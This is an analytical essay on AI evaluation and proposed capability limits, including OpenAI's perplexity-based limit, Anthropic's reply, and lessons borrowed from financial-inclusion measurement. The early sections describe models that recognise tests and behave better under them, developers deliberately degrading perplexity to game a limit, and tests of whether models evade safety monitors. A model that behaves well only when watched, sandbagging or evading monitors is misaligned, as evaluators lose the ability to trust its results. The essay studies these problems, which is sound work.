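In AI, the party being measured can be the model as well as its developer. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, describe signs that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more such signs than before. A model can learn to tell test scenarios from real requests because the scenarios tend to have features that real requests lack, so nobody has to program it to detect tests, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars.

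Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of cases when it takes them for real, recognises a share r of the tests, and always behaves well in those. Then

recorded rate = (1 − r)f

If f is 4 percent and the model recognises 20 percent of the tests, the recorded rate is 3.2 percent. If a successor had the same f but recognised 80 percent of the tests, its recorded rate would be 0.8 percent, making it appear four times as safe.

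This is the worst case, but a model may also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would refuse to do in a real situation. Researchers can compare cases where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with cases where it doesn't, but they will miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down.

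### OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity

These problems make it hard to base a safety rule on benchmark scores. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week later, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase.

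A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that did come next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and lower is better. A value of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and a value of 0.69 means about 50 percent (these are geometric means, and assume natural logarithms). Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which among other things teaches it to solve problems and write code.

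Pachocki's main reason is that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the key paragraph in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post. In it, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He also expects the main methods of auditing models to work less well and models to recognise tests more often. Developers would therefore commit not to pass an agreed limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

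For this purpose, perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It doesn't depend on someone having thought of the right tasks, and it measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage when a model has the most opportunity to learn what earns a good score.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code kept out of training. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

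The way the curve was measured may partly explain its shape. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o and that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

### Kaplan's reply

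Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI developed:

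| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart.

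These comparisons suit Kaplan's argument, and across a wider range the two measures do improve together. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has improved alongside reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But Techkoll reports that two capability indices, from Epoch AI and METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which raises scores on the indices but which perplexity doesn't measure. If they are right, each measure covers a part of capability that the other misses, and neither is faulty.

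In Kaplan's summary, loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Kenya's access rate was similar, in that lacking access was a fairly reliable sign of poor financial health but having it meant little. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is weak evidence that it isn't. A safety limit depends on the weaker inference, because it treats every model on the permitted side as manageable.

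A limit would also shift labs' effort to other ways of improving models. Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining alone could push labs towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns in its post that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, because unused improvements would accumulate and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could then catch up very quickly.

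### How a developer could game the limit

A limit on AI capability would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, the reverse of their incentive on an ordinary benchmark. Larsen and colleagues object that perplexity can be gamed in this way. They imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives that letter a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z and it looks like a very weak model.

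Auditors would notice that, but a milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose some symbol makes up 1 percent of the tokens in the test text, and a developer trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million. Each occurrence then adds 13.8 to the total instead of about 0.9, so the average rises by 0.01 × 12.9 = 0.13. That increase would cancel about ten months of progress at the 2026 rate, and a little more training could probably undo it.

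The average loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their averages are 0.92 and 0.71, and only the second looks close to Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing averages per token would make Anthropic's models look nearer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

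Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks the limit must be easy to game by raising perplexity while hardly touching the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivially easy, but considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives. The two views are compatible if auditors check compliance with the limit. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and retrain the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They admit some cases would be unclear, such as a lab that switches to a training objective other than predicting the next token.

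Even so, they favour the proposal. They think a delay is worthwhile even if progress later speeds up, that an incomplete limit is better than none, and that companies could amend the standard as people found ways around it. They also list four weaknesses that Pachocki had named, including the difficulty of comparing labs and the omission of advances outside pretraining. Some of Kaplan's criticism is therefore aimed at a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed more than that.

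According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the labs. The three measures cover much more of the construct, but developers could game them too. A lab can lower a capability score with a poor test setup, and a model that recognises an evasion test may hold back.

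Stein-Perlman prefers to limit computing power. But Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed, so a limit at that level would have allowed those models.

### What would show that the yardstick is fit for use

Labs would first need comparable figures. A third party could run every lab's pretrained models on the same unpublished texts and report the loss per character. OpenAI's sample consists only of its own code, so the texts should also include science, ordinary prose and other languages. If the models ranked differently on different kinds of text, a single limit would depend on an arbitrary choice of text.

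A limit on perplexity also requires an upper bound on what a model with a given loss can do after further training. In Kaplan's figures, models with the same loss differ by 22 points on the capability index. If repeated experiments showed that reinforcement learning never adds more than some fixed amount, a regulator could allow for that amount and set the limit early enough. But if the amount keeps growing as methods improve, any fixed margin will soon be too small. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that further training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would come too late.

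Pachocki's prediction about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 allows a criterion test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of the published graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. Labs could write down their predictions now, including when they expect monitoring to start failing, and compare them with what happens. Finding the same abilities at about the same loss in several labs would be good evidence for a common limit.

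Finally, someone should test whether companies could cheat the limit. One team could build a model that scores badly on perplexity but keeps all its ability, and a second team of auditors could try to identify it among several models. If the auditors regularly failed, the limit would constrain only companies that already intended to comply.

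## What AI evaluation can borrow from inclusion measurement, and where the comparison fails

The World Bank has kept account ownership as its headline figure despite the criticism, but now publishes much more data alongside it. AI researchers have proposed similar practices for benchmarks, though they mostly took the ideas from psychological and educational testing.

### Separate figures for access, use and financial health

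Klapper and colleagues cover access, use and financial health in separate parts of the Findex report instead of combining them in an index. This avoids having to agree on weights for each measure, and readers can see that account ownership grew between 2021 and 2024 while financial resilience did not.

Because the same people answer all the questions, the World Bank can also look for the reasons behind a gap. Many employers and governments in low- and middle-income economies still pay people in cash, and 62 percent of those people already have an account. Their employer or government would have to start paying into those accounts, because opening more accounts would not help this group.

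AI evaluations could likewise report how a model scores by itself, how well people do when they work with it, and whether those people end up better off. The 2025 medical trial reported the first two, and people working with the models did far worse than the models alone.

CGAP calls account ownership necessary but not sufficient for resilience. "Necessary" is too strong, because family and friends are the most common source of emergency money and can give it in cash. Similarly, a high benchmark score may not be necessary for a model to be useful. A model that knows less medicine but asks better questions could help patients more than a higher-scoring one.

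### Evidence from providers and from users

Banks' records show how many transactions customers make, but only the customers can explain why they leave an account unused. Knowledge about AI systems is similarly divided. The developer knows which version of a model is running and how it did in testing, while a hospital using the model sees the patients and what its staff do with the model's advice. Reynolds argues that neither can check the whole argument from benchmark to use on its own. The hospital needs to know when the developer changes the model, and the developer needs to know about failures its tests missed.

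Asking users works only for things they can report accurately, which excludes the deposits in Malawi and the time savings in METR's first trial. Patients could probably say whether they followed a chatbot's advice, but not whether the advice was right.

### Releasing individual answers

Klapper and colleagues publish each respondent's anonymised answers, with notes on what changed in each version of the data. Balliester Reis could therefore build an index without running a survey. Klapper and colleagues say readers can also use an online tool to reproduce any figure in the report.

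*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes the same for benchmarks. Each record would contain the question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its answer and its score.

With such records, anyone can check whether strong models get a question right more often than weak ones, as they should. The researchers calculate the correlation, across models, between the score on one question and the total score on all the others. For one question in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the correlation was 0.84. For two others it was near zero or negative, so models that did well on the rest of the exam were no more likely to get them right. Such questions may be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong.

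The records can also show that a test measures something unintended. One part of bAbI, a set of simple puzzles, tests deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? The researchers used factor analysis to group questions on which the same models tended to succeed. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 98 percent of those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models therefore seem to have differed partly in which animal they tended to name, not only in how well they reasoned.

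Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Overall scores typically changed by about 0.7 percentage points, while scores on single questions changed by about 6.8 points. The Findex cannot detect offsetting changes in individuals' account ownership, because it interviews a new sample in each round.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* shows that releasing model outputs and scores is practical. It came with both for all 53 models, so critics who disagree with its benchmark labels can change them and repeat the analysis.

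### Fixed questions and marked breaks

Klapper and colleagues keep the questionnaires, methods and glossaries from earlier Findex rounds online, so readers can check whether the wording of a question has changed. The latest report also has a map of the economies where Gallup changed its interview method. Readers can therefore tell which trends may be unreliable, but not how much the change in method affected them.

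AI testers can measure such effects by running the same model with the old and new versions of the software around a benchmark, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, but Gallup cannot go back to 2021 and interview in person the people it interviewed by phone.

Benchmarks also wear out faster than survey questions. Developers designed MMLU-Pro as a harder successor to MMLU, but according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a substantial share of its questions are already very easy for models released after June 2024. (Account ownership wears out too, since it says little about the differences between countries where nearly everyone has an account.)

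When testers replace a benchmark, they need to run some models on both versions. Even then, they may have no simple way to join the two series of scores. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.0 of its index to version 4.1, Kimi K2.6 lost more points than Claude Opus 4.8, so adding a fixed number of points to the new scores would not make them comparable with the old ones. To get a reliable trend, testers need to rerun the older models, which they can do only while the developers keep those models available.

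### Nomological networks for AI abilities

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to say what else should be true if a test measured a trait. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* turns this into a procedure for evaluating AI, using reasoning as the example.

Researchers start with a theory of how reasoning relates to specific tasks and to other abilities. The paper's theory is Cattell–Horn–Carroll, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. In this theory, reasoning covers narrow tasks such as solving syllogisms and continuing a sequence like 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. It should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. According to the paper, reasoning should also be independent of emotional intelligence.

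The researchers then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check it separately. For example, two independently made benchmarks of sequence continuation should rank models similarly. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores, and the researchers test whether it correlates with the other abilities as the theory predicts. If it doesn't, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. According to the paper, researchers would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have less experience than psychologists in validating tests.

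The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects to this approach because correlations cannot show that an ability causes the scores. The paper replies that checking for the predicted correlations is still a necessary test, because they should appear if an ability does cause the scores. It considers Borsboom's alternative, which requires showing that the ability exists and causes the scores, too demanding for language models.

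A more practical problem is that the theory describes people, and Kearns points out that human populations have nothing like the scaling laws that link a language model's performance to its size. Suppose that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated among models of the same size, but that scores for each correlate at 0.8 with size. The two scores will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 across all models, and the prediction that they are independent would fail even if both tests were good. Researchers should therefore make such predictions for models of similar size, or adjust for size before testing them.

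### A worked example: medical advice

Suppose a company claims that its model is safe to give medical advice. The claim needs to be narrower before anyone can test it. One version would be that adults who use a particular version of the company's app for new symptoms are no more likely to delay urgent care than adults who use their usual sources. The evidence might then look like this:

| Level | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
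|---|---|---|
| The model by itself | It gives sound advice when it has all the facts | Unpublished written cases, with clinicians grading how serious each error is |
| The conversation | It gets the facts it needs from users | Real conversations with the kinds of people who will use the app |
| The user's decision | Users understand the advice and act on it | A trial that randomly assigns people to the app or their usual sources |
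| Health | Users do not delay urgent care more often | Follow-up of both groups, including emergency visits |
| Later versions | The results still hold | New tests when the model or the app changes |

Good results at every level may still not support the claim, because evidence for each of two steps is not automatically evidence for the two together. Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle. Before combining two studies, a researcher should check whether they match in the system tested, the people or cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The 2025 medical trial and the trial run through Google's health app used different chatbots and measured different outcomes, so good conversations in one cannot make up for poor decisions in the other.

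Even studies that match can mislead. Suppose a clinic has nurses check a chatbot's advice before patients see it. The clinic tests two models on the same 1,000 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 40 | 20 |
| Caught by nurses | 38 | 10 |
| Unsafe answers that reach patients | 2 | 10 |

Model B gives half as many unsafe answers as model A, but they are more convincing, and the nurses miss half of them. If the clinic knew only that nurses catch 80 percent of unsafe answers overall (48 out of 60), it would expect 8 unsafe answers to reach patients from model A and 4 from model B. It would wrongly choose model B, even though the error rates and the overall catch rate were correct.

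The clinic could avoid the problem by testing the whole service directly, with its own patients and nurses. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the direct evidence takes the place of the argument from the benchmark. The test would support a decision about this service, but if the clinic tested only one model, it would learn nothing about whether benchmark scores predict safety. Similarly, a government can measure financial health directly without finding out whether account ownership predicts it.

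An evaluation can reach different conclusions about different uses of the same system. In Reynolds' example, which uses invented results, a law firm will accept defects in at most 3 percent of an AI system's research memos after lawyers review them. For one type of question, 1 of 200 memos has a defect, and the upper bound on the true rate is 2.35 percent, so the evidence supports using the system. For another type, 18 of 200 have defects, and the lower bound is 5.9 percent, so the evidence counts against it. When irrelevant cases are added to the search results for the first type, 2 of 200 memos have defects, and the upper bound is 3.11 percent, so the evidence is inconclusive. A clinic might likewise find good evidence for using a chatbot with coughs and poor evidence for using it with chest pain.

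Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and compare the app with the alternatives. An app that sometimes gives bad advice may be better than asking nobody but worse than calling a nurse, so whether it helps people depends on what they would have done without it.

### Differences between the two fields

The Findex samples people to estimate a share of a population, whereas a benchmark samples tasks to estimate the ability of one system. Running a model on the same 500 tasks 20 times shows how consistent it is, but doesn't create a sample of 10,000 tasks. Random selection from a defined population is still a good idea if developers apply it to tasks. Benchmarks could also report results separately by language or kind of request, as the World Bank does for women, poorer adults and rural residents.

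Nomological networks, which check whether measures relate to each other as theory predicts, suit test scores better than account ownership. A test answer is only a sign of ability, whereas an account is part of financial inclusion, and the parts of inclusion need not correlate. Reporting access, use and outcomes separately makes sense in both fields, since people can fail to benefit from an account or a capable model for much the same reasons.

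The World Bank can post its survey questions online in nine languages because reading them in advance does not make someone more likely to have an account. AI testers cannot be as open, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its score.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that a public list of test questions would help developers remove them from training data, and that individual answers would help outsiders look for contamination. The first argument applies only to developers who want to remove the questions. The paper's other suggestions are more convincing. Testers could keep some questions private, give access only to people whose identity they have checked, or publish everything after a fixed delay. Outsiders could then audit old scores in full, but would have to rely on auditors with special access for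 the newest ones.

Models also change much faster than countries. Kearns shows that the computing power used to train language models has been growing tenfold about every 1.2 years. At that rate, it would grow about 300-fold in the three years between two Findex rounds. A survey every three years is frequent enough for account ownership, which rarely changes much within a year. For AI, retesting whenever the model, its tools or its users change makes more sense. Because these changes can cause frequent breaks in a series, marking the breaks matters even more.

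AI evaluation has an advantage because models are easier to test than people. Psychologists can seldom get the same people to sit dozens of tests, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks together can give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors should average out. This works only if the errors are unrelated. If the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten benchmarks still has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37 percent of the error variance of a single one, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 30 percent. Benchmarks that use the same AI judge are likely to have related errors, so testers should vary their methods as well as add tests.

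Researchers can also look inside a model, and household surveys have no equivalent. But *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* notes that this work has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about a particular place. Such work cannot yet replace testing for an ability as broad as reasoning.

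### Is validation too slow and too expensive?

A common objection is that validation takes too long for such a fast-moving field. A trial that follows patients for a year may finish after the company has replaced the model being tested.

Reynolds answers that an update requires new evidence only for the steps it affects. In the medical example, the clinic could reuse its written cases, grading rules and methods for recruiting patients, and could run a new model through the written cases in a day. Evidence about the nurses would be harder to reuse, because how many errors they catch may depend on the model, as in the comparison of models A and B. The clinic would need at least a small new test of the nurses' work.

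The objection is strongest for effects on health, which take time to appear. A clinic could keep using the version it tested, if the developer allows it. Otherwise, it may have to accept that nobody knows how the newest model affects patients' health. Reynolds agrees that rapid changes can make some uses impractical, but points out that slow testing doesn't turn evidence about an old model into evidence about a new one.

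Cost depends mostly on how strong a claim a company wants to make. To show that dangerous advice occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, it needs about 3,000 conversations with no such advice. If a clinician takes ten minutes to review each one, the review takes 500 hours. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 5,000 hours. If a firm cannot afford this, Reynolds would let it start with a small audit, a period in which the system runs alongside normal work without affecting it, and an incident log. The firm could then justify only a narrow use, which it could extend as evidence accumulates.

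Releasing individual answers takes much less work, because testers already have them. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, someone still has to convert, check and upload the data, and maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort. But researchers currently repeat much of this work each time they collect results from different sources.

### Are crude numbers better than none?

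Others argue that a crude number everyone can compare is better than a careful one that hardly anyone has. Account ownership, for example, clearly shows that far fewer people have accounts in Niger than in Kenya. Benchmarks are similarly good enough to show overall progress.

But a crude number can be worse than none if it ranks things in the wrong order. Reynolds cites a study that gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism and racism in people. The questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicted, but the models' ranking on them ran opposite to their ranking by behavior in matching tasks. Someone who chose a model by its questionnaire score would probably have done worse than by choosing at random.

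Testers could therefore check whether a crude score at least ranks a few models in the right order on the outcome that matters. This check needs several models, but much less precision than estimating how often each one fails. If the order is right, the score may be good enough to decide which models to test further.

Benchmark developers could also name a score after what they counted. The World Bank reports the share of adults with an account, and the figure is accurate enough under that name. Developers could report the share of grade-school mathematics problems a model solves, and call it a measure of reasoning only once they have evidence that it is one.
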